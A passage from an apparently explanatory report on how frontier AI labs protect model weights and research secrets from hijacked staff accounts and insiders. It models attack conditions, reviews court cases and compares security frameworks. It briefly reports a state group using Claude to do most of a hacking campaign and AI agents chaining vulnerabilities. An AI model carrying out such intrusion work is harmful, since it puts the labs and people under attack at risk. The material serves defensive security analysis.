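Without a limit, the model's size is only a modest obstacle. The Disney hacker took about 1.1 terabytes from Slack, slightly more than this model. With the limit, the lab has almost three years to notice the copying, and the thief can't run the full model until the last part arrives. By then the model would also be badly out of date. If methods kept improving at their 2012–2023 pace, training an equally good model would take about a seventeenth of the original computing power.

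The limit works only if all copies of the weights are behind it. A researcher might have left a copy on a less protected server, or someone might carry one out on a storage device. An administrator may be able to raise the limit, and so may an attacker using the administrator's login. If the lab sets the limit per account rather than for the whole system, an attacker with ten accounts needs only 100 days. Smaller models also take less time to steal. At one byte per parameter, a model with 20 billion parameters would take 20 days.

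An attacker who only wants to try an unreleased model could send it questions without copying its weights, as anyone who found the xAI key on GitHub could have done. The limit of 1 gigabyte a day also does almost nothing to protect research secrets, since the folder in the table uses only 1% of a day's allowance. The 1-gigabyte figure is an illustration, because no lab appears to have published the limit it uses.

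### What would have to go wrong?

Suppose an attacker already controls an employee's private account or home computer. To steal the weights, the attacker still needs all of the following to be true:

1. The account or device gives access to a working company login.
2. That login has permission to read the weights, or the attacker can use it to get one that does.
3. The attacker can reach a readable copy. An encrypted copy is useless without the key.
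4. The whole copy can leave the lab despite any upload limit.
5. Nobody notices and stops the copying in time.

Estimating a chance for each condition and multiplying them can be misleading. The next table does this for an imaginary lab where 2% of staff administer the servers that hold the weights. The percentages are invented, and only the way they combine matters.

| Condition | Most staff (98%) | Server administrators (2%) | Average over all staff |
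|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens a company login | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2. Permission to read the weights | 5% | 100% | 6.9% |
| 3. A readable copy | 20% | 100% | 21.6% |
| 4. The copy can leave | 10% | 50% | 10.8% |
| 5. Nobody stops it | 25% | 50% | 25.5% |
| Column multiplied together | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 12,000 |

For most staff, the chance is tiny, even though no single condition is very unlikely. Halving any one of the five percentages halves the overall chance, so the lab can reduce the risk by working on whichever step is easiest to fix.

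The 1 in 12,000 in the last column is wrong, however, because it comes from multiplying averages. An attacker who hijacks a random employee's account has a 2% chance of getting an administrator's, where the attack works 1 time in 20, and a 98% chance of getting someone else's, where it works 1 time in 20,000. The overall chance of success is therefore about 1 in 950, which is about 13 times higher.

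Treating the conditions as independent was a mistake, because an administrator's login meets the second and third together. It also helps with the fourth, because an administrator may be able to raise the upload limit, and with the fifth, because moving large files looks like part of the job. LastPass had this last problem when an attacker used a real engineer's credentials. In the imaginary lab, about 95% of the risk comes from the 2% of staff who are administrators.

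Even 1 in 950 is too low if the attacker knows who runs the servers and goes after those people first, as the LastPass attacker did. The relevant figure is then closer to 1 in 20.

Brockman writes that OpenAI is designing its systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail together. Controls that all accept the same login aren't independent. Suppose the imaginary lab required a second person to approve any large copy, and an attacker could get that approval one time in ten. The administrators' 1 in 20 chance would then become 1 in 200. The second person would need a separate login, because otherwise the attacker could approve the copy too.

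Far fewer things have to go wrong for an attacker to steal a research secret than to steal model weights. If Lena has discussed unpublished work in a private account, the attacker only has to find the right messages and understand them. If she hasn't, the attacker needs a work login that opens the team's chat or documents, and most research staff must have one.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

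No public report up to early December 2026 appears to confirm that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights from the lab that trained it, by any route. In the known incidents, the 2023 intruder took details from discussions, and Cathedral reached business systems. Yildirim mentions another case, in which a former OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room, where it could have picked up secrets but not weights.

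The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI took more than a year to become public, and a lab might never discover that someone had copied its weights. A government that had stolen a model would have good reason to use it in secret.

Rivals also have a cheaper way to copy much of what a model can do, called distillation. They send the model a large number of questions and train their own model on the answers. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of doing this to US models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly made millions of requests, partly through proxies that hid their origin and through subscriptions that teams of developers shared.

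Distillation doesn't require an employee's account or access to the weights, and it probably makes theft less attractive to a company that wants to catch up with released models. But it produces an imitation rather than an exact copy, and customers can't normally send questions to a model the lab hasn't released, so anyone who wants the newest model still has a reason to steal it.

### How likely is it?

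The main reason for worry is that AI can now do much of an attacker's work between first logging in and stealing files. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for 80% to 90% of the operational work in a hacking campaign, including scanning networks, searching internal systems and packaging stolen data. According to Chowdhary, the campaign targeted roughly 30 organisations. An attacker would need these skills to get from an ordinary employee's login to one with more access.

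AI agents can also combine weaknesses that would be harmless separately, as they did with leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws in the Hugging Face incident. Brockman says the incident showed that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks. He warns that models anyone can download are only a few months behind in hacking ability, so labs can't rely on keeping their own models away from attackers.

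States can also bring people, money and time to an attack. RAND describes a standard operation by a leading state-backed group as equivalent to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million, and estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 of these a year. For a top priority, the figures rise to 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion. An attacker with these resources can keep trying. If attempts were independent, a method that works 1 time in 20 would have about a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. In practice, a lab that catches the first attempt will probably tighten its security before the next, which would lower those odds.

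In a 2024 report, RAND argued that protecting model weights well enough would need large investments "starting today" if AI improved quickly. Hijacking a personal account is only one way a state might try to get in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods, including bribery, hidden microphones and tampering with a supplier's products. Securing staff accounts perfectly would remove one of the cheapest methods but leave most of the others open.

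There is also good reason to doubt that compromised personal accounts would lead to stolen model weights. Outsiders have repeatedly got into labs' systems, but no public case ended with the weights being stolen. However, Hacktron stopped its test once it had proved its point, and Anthropic cut Cathedral off, so neither test shows how far a determined attacker would have got.

Defenders can also use AI, with full access to their own systems. At OpenAI, AI now sorts almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them, and it continually searches for routes an attacker could take. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports similar work on a large scale at Anthropic. The 18,000 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the issues were serious or how many remain, but it suggests that an attacker could have found a lot before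 the fixes.

The doubts are more convincing for an ordinary researcher. Someone who hijacks Lena's email is far more likely to find a useful conversation than to steal a model. The risk is greater with an administrator of the servers that hold the weights, because a state could spend months targeting that one person, and a single stolen login might meet most of the conditions.

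## What does research on insider threats add?

An attacker could steal a server administrator's login, but the administrator could also copy the weights on purpose. Research on insider threats covers both. An insider is anyone with authorised access. CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied insiders since the early 2000s and counts people who cause harm by accident as well as those who intend it. CISA makes the same split in its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2020). Security teams often use three groups:

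- Malicious insiders misuse their access on purpose, for money, revenge or another employer.
- Careless insiders make a mistake or ignore a rule without meaning any harm, like the xAI employee who made a company key public on GitHub.
- Deceived or compromised insiders have lost control of their access to an outsider, like the LastPass engineer whose home computer recorded a master password.

These groups overlap. CERT's 2013 study of unintentional insiders grouped phishing victims with people who had lost equipment or published data by mistake. The Okta employee who saved a company password to a personal Google account was careless first and then probably compromised. The distinction still matters after an incident, because a lab should cut off a malicious employee but needs the help of one whose account was hijacked.

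### Telling a hijacker from the owner

A login system checks credentials but doesn't verify who is typing. If an attacker signs in with an employee's credentials, the logs show that employee opening files they are allowed to open. Defenders therefore compare each session with the employee's usual behaviour.

| Signal | Attacker using Lena's login from elsewhere | Attacker working through Lena's own computer | Lena taking files herself |
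|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Usually new | Her usual one | Her usual one |
| Location | Often unfamiliar | Her usual one | Her usual one |
| Timing | Perhaps while she is asleep | Perhaps while she is away from the keyboard | Often shortly before she resigns |
| Volume | Often unusually high | Often unusually high | Often unusually high |

A new device in an unfamiliar place is the best clue to a stolen login, but Lena produces the same clue when she takes a new laptop to a conference. The clue is also missing if the attacker controls Lena's own computer. Timing and volume may still look odd, but they don't show who is responsible. The security team could phone Lena to ask whether she made a large download, but she might say no in all three cases.

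CERT found that insiders who steal intellectual property often do so within about a month of leaving, so many companies check a departing employee's recent downloads. Two cases from AI companies show that this check can miss a lot. In both, an insider used a personal account to move company files out, rather than an attacker using one to get in.

### How Google's files reached a personal account

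Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. Copying the files' contents into a notes app on his work laptop and uploading the notes as PDFs helped him avoid immediate detection.

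| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding begins uploading files |
| June 2022 | A Chinese startup offers him a job as chief technology officer |
| May 2, 2023 | The main series of uploads ends |
| By May 30, 2023 | He founds his own AI company in China |
| December 2, 2023 | While in China, he uploads more files to a second personal account |
| December 8, 2023 | He tells a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signs a statement that he has deleted every copy |
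| December 26, 2023 | He resigns |
| December 29, 2023 | Google learns that he has presented himself to investors as a chief executive, searches his past activity and finds the earlier uploads |

Google logged transfers to outside storage and required two-factor login, but it took more than 19 months to discover Ding's first uploads. Two-factor login didn't help because Ding was using his own account. The logs contained the evidence, but Google found it only after it had another reason to suspect him.

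Google caught the engineer's December upload within six days, but accepted a signed statement from him that was false. It found his earlier uploads three weeks later, nine days before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises trial evidence that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer after signing the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned.

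A check of the 30 days before he resigned would have found the December upload but not the 1,000 files, because the main series of uploads had ended almost eight months earlier.

The case also exposed a weakness in location data. Badge and login records don't show who used the badge or password. Google has an automatic alert for an employee who logs in from one place while their badge opens a door in another. On three days in December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his US office while he was in China, which made him appear to be at work. The indictment doesn't say whether the alert went off.

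Ding's personal account created a second risk for Google. Anyone who hijacked the account could have taken the files stored there without accessing Google's network. There is no sign that anyone did, but for 19 months Google didn't know the files were there, so it could not have noticed such a theft.

### The charges and the sentence

In March 2024, prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. By February 2025 they had raised this to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. A jury convicted him on all 14 in January 2026.

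Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions on August 20 (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The charge requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, Chhabria found too little evidence of that. Ding's known links were to Chinese companies, including his own.

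On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the seven thefts, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that prosecutors are appealing the loss of the espionage convictions, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

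It is unclear how closely Google guarded the files. The indictment says that Google restricted the trade secrets to staff who needed them, but the defence disputed this at trial. *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (Poritz, 2026) reports that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents in dispute, and that some carried no confidentiality notice. If the defence was right, a hijacker could have opened many of the same documents with almost any Google employee's login, not just Ding's.

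The theft did not take much skill either. The judge said the evidence showed it was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

### What xAI alleges against Xuechen Li

The second case rests mostly on allegations. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, of copying trade secrets from his work laptop to storage he controlled on July 25, 2025. That same day, he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI when he resigned three days later.

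xAI says that he renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs to hide the copying. It also says that he admitted the theft in a handwritten document and in meetings, with his lawyer present. On August 1, a week after the alleged copying, he signed a departure certificate. xAI's form for this commits leavers to returning company files and deleting any copies on personal systems. If the allegations are true, the certificate was worth as little as Ding's statement.

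Li later let xAI search his devices and accounts. But xAI alleges that he had already changed the password on an important account, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). It also alleges that he had not disclosed other accounts. A lab can lock a work laptop remotely, as Google did with Ding's, but it needs the owner's cooperation or a court order to get into a personal account.

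xAI went to court. Judge Rita Lin found that its evidence was strong enough for a temporary order, which is a long way from finding that Li stole anything. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) told him to hand over his personal devices and accounts, such as Gmail and iCloud, for up to 14 days so that examiners could remove xAI's material. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion. Lin left open whether the constitutional right against self-incrimination allowed him to refuse parts of the order. That was a live issue, because Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported a criminal investigation as well.

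OpenAI withdrew the job offer before Li started. No court appears to have ruled publicly on whether he took the secrets. xAI also sued OpenAI. Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did but not what OpenAI did. She dismissed it again in June without allowing another attempt, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

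Even a lab with a stronger case would struggle to prove that a rival had used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by a lawyer who specialises in such disputes, points out that developers can't fully explain how their own models work, so an outsider would find it very hard to trace a capability to one stolen file. A lab therefore can't count on the courts to remedy a theft it failed to notice.

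### Why do insiders turn, and could an attacker help them along?

The best-known account of how people become malicious insiders is the critical-path model. Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers set it out in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), drawing on past cases of espionage and other insider crime. The path has four parts:

1. Predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules or contacts with people who might exploit the employee.
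2. Stressors, which can be personal, professional or financial, such as a divorce, a missed promotion or a debt.
3. Concerning behaviour that others could notice, such as security violations or unexplained travel.
4. A poor response from the employer, which may ignore the warning signs, investigate badly or make a grievance worse.

The risk rises as these factors accumulate. Ding's case fits the later parts of the path fairly well. He spent almost five months in China, took part in fundraising for another company and uploaded files, and Google at first accepted his word. Little is public about his predispositions or stressors, so it's unclear whether his case fits the whole path.

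The model doesn't apply to a hijacked account. Lena can be happy, solvent and loyal and still scan a malicious QR code, so managers who watch for troubled employees will get no warning.

But the model suggests what an attacker could learn from Lena's private accounts. Most predispositions and stressors lie outside work, where an employer sees little of them. Someone reading her email and Signal messages might learn about a sick parent, a tax bill, an affair, a visa problem or her anger at being passed over. A spy could use this kind of information to decide which of several thousand employees to approach, and whether to offer money, sympathy or a threat. The spy could also learn where her relatives live, which matters if a hostile government can reach any of them.

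Bribery may work less well at a frontier lab than elsewhere, because a bribe means little to someone with millions of dollars in shares, though that person can still be blackmailed. Financial data would help an attacker find employees who might still be tempted by money, such as a recent recruit with few shares or someone who has borrowed heavily against their shares.

The clearest case of a state recruiting technology staff happened at Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo managed its Middle East media partnerships, and a Saudi official gave him a luxury watch and at least $200,000. In return, he looked up private information about users who had criticised the Saudi government. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other crimes, and he received a three-and-a-half-year sentence. The *Appendix* (2025) to his Supreme Court petition records that the trial judge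 refused to overturn the verdict in December 2022.

Prosecutors also accuse an engineer, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up more than 6,000 accounts for the same official over about six months in 2015. His job gave him no reason to look them up, so a monitoring system should catch lookups on that scale. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him and has never stood trial.

The official does not appear to have hijacked anyone's account. Abouammo's job involved dealing with prominent people in the region, so the first contact looked like ordinary work. The case is good evidence that states recruit insiders at technology companies and can do so without stolen messages.

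There is less evidence of attackers using stolen data to coerce people. The Disney hacker threatened an employee, but not to recruit a spy. No attacker is publicly known to have used a hijacked account to recruit or blackmail someone at a frontier lab, though a victim would have strong reasons not to report it.

### How far can the research be trusted?

Researchers have few good cases. CERT has collected many more than anyone else, but largely from court records and news reports, which leave out insiders whose employers didn't notice or settled the matter quietly. The critical-path model has the same problem. A disciplined thief may show no warning signs, and if unstable or careless people are easier to catch, a model built from those caught will overstate how troubled insiders usually are.

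Stressors are also easy to find in the life of a convicted spy, because most people have some. To know whether divorce predicts theft, researchers would need to compare divorce rates among thieves and similar colleagues who stole nothing, and such comparisons are rare.

Surveys produce larger numbers but have their own bias. A 2023 Ponemon Institute survey, paid for by the insider-risk company DTEX, attributed 55% of insider incidents to negligence, 25% to malice and 20% to outsiders who had outwitted an employee, mainly by stealing credentials. The survey covered organisations that had already suffered an incident, so it can't show how common incidents are, and its sponsor sells products to prevent them. The ranking is plausible, since mistakes are more common than crimes, but these percentages ignore severity, so a misplaced email counts as much as a stolen model.

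### Why would most alerts be false?

Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, and in a given year three of them are real cases, either malicious or hijacked. A detector catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- True alerts: 3 × 0.90 = 2.7
- False alerts: 2,997 × 0.01 ≈ 30

Only about one alert in 12 is real, even though the detector is decent. Innocent employees outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more false alerts than true ones. The next table varies the assumptions.

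| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 2.7 | 30 | 8% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 3 | 30 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 2.7 | 3 | 47% |
| Two independent checks, each 90% and 1% | 2.4 | 0.3 | 89% |

Catching every real case barely improves the share of alerts that are real, while cutting false alarms by 90% raises it to almost half. Requiring two checks to agree appears to raise it further, though it misses slightly more real cases. But this assumes the checks are independent, and in practice they would not be. When Lena takes her new laptop to a conference abroad, the device, location and timing all look wrong at once.

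A yearly false-alarm rate also makes the detector look better than it is. If it wrongly flagged 1% of staff every working day, the lab would get about 30 false alerts a day, or 7,500 a year. Analysts with that many would soon start closing alerts unread, including real ones.

Such detectors can look much better in published tests than they would at a lab. Companies rarely share real employee records, so researchers often use artificial ones that CERT created for the purpose. One popular version has 1,000 invented employees, 70 of them malicious. With that version, the same detector would produce 63 true alerts and about nine false ones, so 87% of its alerts would be right, compared with 8% at the lab with three real cases in 3,000.

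A lab can make an alert more likely to be right by focusing its monitoring on the staff who could do the most harm. Suppose that 60 of the 3,000 employees administer the servers that hold the weights, and that one of the three real cases is among them. For that group, the detector would give on average 0.9 true alerts and 0.6 false ones, so about 60% of the alerts would be right. This depends on attackers concentrating on administrators, which they have good reason to do.

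When an alert flags someone, odds of one in 12 are too low to treat them as a suspect, but the lab can reasonably end their sessions and ask them to log in again with a security key. This takes an innocent employee a minute and locks out a hijacker who has only a stolen session, but it doesn't stop a malicious insider, who has the key.

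## What do lab security frameworks require?

The main security frameworks for frontier AI contain very little about staff's personal accounts. They focus on model weights, and their rules for employees mostly concern work logins, work devices and background checks. RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights is the most detailed, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind use its security levels as a benchmark.

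### RAND's catalogue of attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. The list runs from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins.

RAND covers personal accounts under stolen credentials, where it warns about employees who use the same password at home and at work. Hackers got into Dropbox in 2012 with an employee's reused password that had leaked from LinkedIn. RAND also lists the LastPass case and notes that a fix for the flaw in the engineer's media software had been available for more than two years.

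The experts rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. A method counted as successful only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so taking over a company device with no useful permissions didn't count. By the same rule, RAND's framework leaves out fraud, such as hijacking a researcher's X account to advertise a fake token.

The weakest class is the lone amateur described earlier, and the top two are the state operations. The second class is a capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000, and the third is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. RAND also puts insiders in the third class, because they have much less money but much better access.

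### Which rules appear at which level?

RAND's five security levels match the five classes of attacker. A defence generally appears at the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the method it blocks, and each level includes all the defences from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Login | Devices | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A second factor for sensitive access, usually a text message or app | The lab trusts staff to keep sensitive files on company devices | Basic security training |
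| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | A security key for anything that touches the weights | No personal use of work devices | Regular training and phishing drills |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by two people for changes to sensitive code | No personal devices on the network unless they meet company rules | Background checks and an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Long, random passwords and keys | No phones near the network, with few exceptions | Stricter vetting and occasional integrity tests |
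| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | No way to recover a lost key | Frequent physical inspection of devices | Personal protection, and nobody alone with the system |

Level 2 is the first to require phishing-resistant login. Staff must use a security key for every sensitive action, or again after a short interval such as 60 seconds. With that interval, a stolen session token would work for about a minute. But the rule covers only the weights, the code that can access them and the settings that protect them. The team's chat and documents, which may contain research secrets, could still have a login that a relay attack can defeat.

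The device rules also begin at level 2, where "use of work devices for personal activities is prohibited". That rule would have kept the Okta employee's Google profile off the work laptop. At level 3, personal phones and other outside devices "either cannot connect or a similar policy is enforced". This might have stopped the LastPass attacker, who used an engineer's home computer, but only if LastPass had applied the rule to its online password vault as well as its office network.

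Substantial personnel security starts at level 3. The lab checks everyone's background, screens people with access to sensitive systems every six months, and trains staff to notice when someone is trying to recruit or deceive them. RAND points out that level 2 does not cover insiders, even though they are among the biggest risks for a lab at that level.

Level 3 also limits how many people have the most dangerous kinds of access to the weights. RAND suggests letting at most 20 people copy them and at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network. Some of the experts thought the weights could not be safe unless the lab limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

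### What would the highest level take?

RAND judged in 2024 that no lab could yet reach level 5. Some of the necessary equipment didn't exist, and RAND thought labs would probably need help from national security agencies.

Two of the level 5 rules are directly relevant to staff accounts. The first requires that keys protecting the weights have no recovery route, so an attacker can't trick a support desk into resetting them, but a lab that loses a key also loses the data. The second requires guards and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people who handle sensitive material, to make them harder to threaten or extort. RAND asks labs to protect employees themselves outside work only at this level, and it doesn't mention their email or phones.

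In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels to research secrets. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people know all of it and few devices hold it. At level 3 a lab classifies its data by sensitivity and separates parts of its network. At levels 4 and 5, researchers might work in shielded, isolated rooms and accept limits on their travel and communication.

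Those limits would disrupt daily work more than guarding the weights does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its secrets. An ordinary researcher there would work under much the same rules as someone at any well-run technology company, while the weights would be protected against most state-backed groups.

### What does Anthropic promise?

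Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two differ widely. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" (security level 4). Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections. It argues that if careful labs paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

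An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, was more specific about attackers. Its ASL-3 security standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. It excluded state-backed groups that specifically target Anthropic, for example by compromising an employee. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", roughly those with lasting access to systems that process the weights. The standard therefore would not have covered a state that hijacked a server administrator's account.

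The 2026 policy goes further on insiders, but only for models that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. At that point, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)", a goal it calls "eyes on everything". For the industry, Anthropic recommends stronger controls that would work even against a malicious chief executive. Most of these would also restrict someone who had hijacked the chief executive's account.

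Neither the plans nor the recommendations mention staff's personal accounts. The closest recommendation is for central control of third-party apps and software updates. That could stop a hostile app on a work account, but not one that an employee approves on a personal X account.

An executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees Anthropic's policy, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer might confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time without testing whether someone with a stolen login could reach the model weights.

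### What do the other labs publish?

Labs revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The other labs' 2025 versions may no longer be current, but little of their content concerns staff accounts.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists security controls for models with dangerous capabilities. These include layered defences, minimal access rights, multi-factor login, device security and outside audits, and OpenAI expects to defend against insiders as well as outsiders. But the framework gives far less detail than RAND on which login method to use or which devices may connect. OpenAI's more recent security announcements, such as its work with Cathedral and Hacktron, are about testing the company's systems.

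The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. It recommends about level 2 for models that give serious help with biological or chemical weapons, and about level 4 for models that can automate AI research. According to RAND, a lab that stopped at level 2 would have no real protection against insiders. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind stresses that one lab's security achieves little if other labs don't match it.

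Meta and xAI published less. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promises to restrict access to its most dangerous models and protect them from theft, as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI aims to prevent a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models, a goal that by implication does not cover state-backed attackers.

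### The EU code and NIST's guidelines

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to companies that sign it and make the most capable models. Each company must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside attackers without state backing. The suggested measures include background checks, multi-factor login, phishing email filters and a ban on sharing accounts. A company may use other measures if they are equally effective.

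OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce the underlying law since August 2026, which gives the code more force than a lab's voluntary promise. However, the security chapter is about protecting models, and it doesn't require a company to do anabout an employee's private Gmail account. It also exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download.

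NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* come closest to covering a private account, because they set out how any online service should handle logins and recovery. At the middle assurance level, US federal agencies must require their own staff and contractors to use a phishing-resistant login, but only have to offer one to the public. A lab could easily copy the staff rule for work accounts.

But NIST wrote the guidelines for whoever runs the login, which is Google for Lena's private email and X for her X account. Neither company has to follow the guidelines for its ordinary users, and Lena's employer can't require them to.

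| Document | Date | Attackers covered | Attackers excluded | Are personal accounts named? | Who checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND on weights | 2024 | Five classes, from amateurs to top states | At each level, the classes above it | Yes, as a source of reused passwords | Nobody; it is voluntary guidance |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on secrets | July 2026 | The same five classes | At each level, the classes above it | Personal devices, as places where secrets end up | Nobody; it is voluntary guidance |
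| Anthropic's policy | July 2026 | Depends on the model's capabilities | The May 2025 version left out states targeting Anthropic and sophisticated insiders | No | Company officers, with an outside review of procedure |
| OpenAI's framework | April 2025 | Insiders and outsiders | None listed | No | Company committees and outside security auditors |
| Google DeepMind's framework | September 2025 | Those matching the RAND level for each capability | Those above that level | No | Company committees |
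| Meta's framework | February 2025 | Hackers and thieves in general | None listed | No | Company management |
| xAI's framework | August 2025 | Motivated attackers without state backing | States, by implication | No | Company management |
| EU code, security chapter | July 2025 | At least insiders and outsiders without state backing | None; less capable models are exempt | No | The EU's AI Office |
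| NIST's guidelines | 2025 | Anyone attacking a login | None listed | Only if the service adopts the guidelines | US agencies, for their own systems |

### Do the frameworks neglect personal accounts?

RAND's report is the best evidence that security frameworks neglect personal accounts and home computers. It identifies both as ways for attackers to get in, but gives labs few rules about either. The ban on personal use of work devices may move some of the risk to home computers, because employees who can't check private email on a work laptop will check it on a computer their employer can't monitor.

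The frameworks also focus on protecting model weights rather than other things an attacker might want. Isolating the servers that hold the weights does not prevent fraud or the theft of unpublished research from a Signal chat. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly fill this gap, but no lab's framework in the table commits to their levels.

A lab has good reason to assume that attackers will get into some employee accounts, because it can't list every account that thousands of employees own, let alone secure them all. It makes more sense to ensure that no single account gives an attacker access to the model weights, however they got into it.

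From level 3 upwards, RAND tells labs to assume that attackers have unexpected access. It argues that controls on insiders also work against outsiders who "masquerade as insiders". Level 3 requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Level 4 also requires labs to wait at least 24 hours before changing the code that controls access to the weights. RAND says this stops someone who controls several employees' devices from proposing and approving a harmful change overnight.

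One of RAND's suggestions for level 3 shows how this can work well and how it can fail. Researchers would run code on a protected server through at most 50 accounts, each allowed to take out 1 gigabyte of results a month. RAND also advises assuming that a usable copy of a model needs only half a byte per parameter, which would make a stolen copy of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example 500 gigabytes.

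| Limit on output | One hijacked account | All 50 hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte a month for each account | About 42 years | 10 months |
| 10 gigabytes a year for all accounts together | 50 years | 50 years |

RAND's second limit is a total of less than 1% of the weights' size per year. The two limits are inconsistent, because 50 researchers using their full allowance would exceed that total by taking out 600 gigabytes a year. As with the upload limit in the earlier example, a total for all accounts is much safer than a limit for each one. RAND reports a heated debate about such limits, with some experts calling them very useful and others saying they would be ineffective and hinder legitimate work.

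For model weights, the better strategy is to assume that accounts will be compromised, but the labs' public commitments don't show that they have implemented it. RAND's strongest defences against a hijacked employee start at level 3, and Anthropic's 2025 standard excluded state-backed hijacking of an administrator, which accounted for most of the risk in the imaginary lab. A lab that relies on protecting the weights has to protect them against that case too.

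The charge of neglect is much stronger for research secrets, because they are in the chats and documents that ordinary staff open every day. Most of these frameworks exist to prevent catastrophic misuse of AI, so they can reasonably leave out cryptocurrency scams. But even if a lab met every commitment in them, scammers could still use its chief scientist's X account to advertise a fake token.

Published frameworks also leave out some of what labs do. OpenAI's 2024 memo on securing staff accounts became public only through a leak, and other labs may have similar advice or stricter rules in private. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to handle legal requirements that go beyond its policy. The lack of public rules on personal accounts therefore shows that labs have made few promises outsiders can check, but it is much weaker evidence about how well they protect their staff.

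## Which protections work before and after a takeover?

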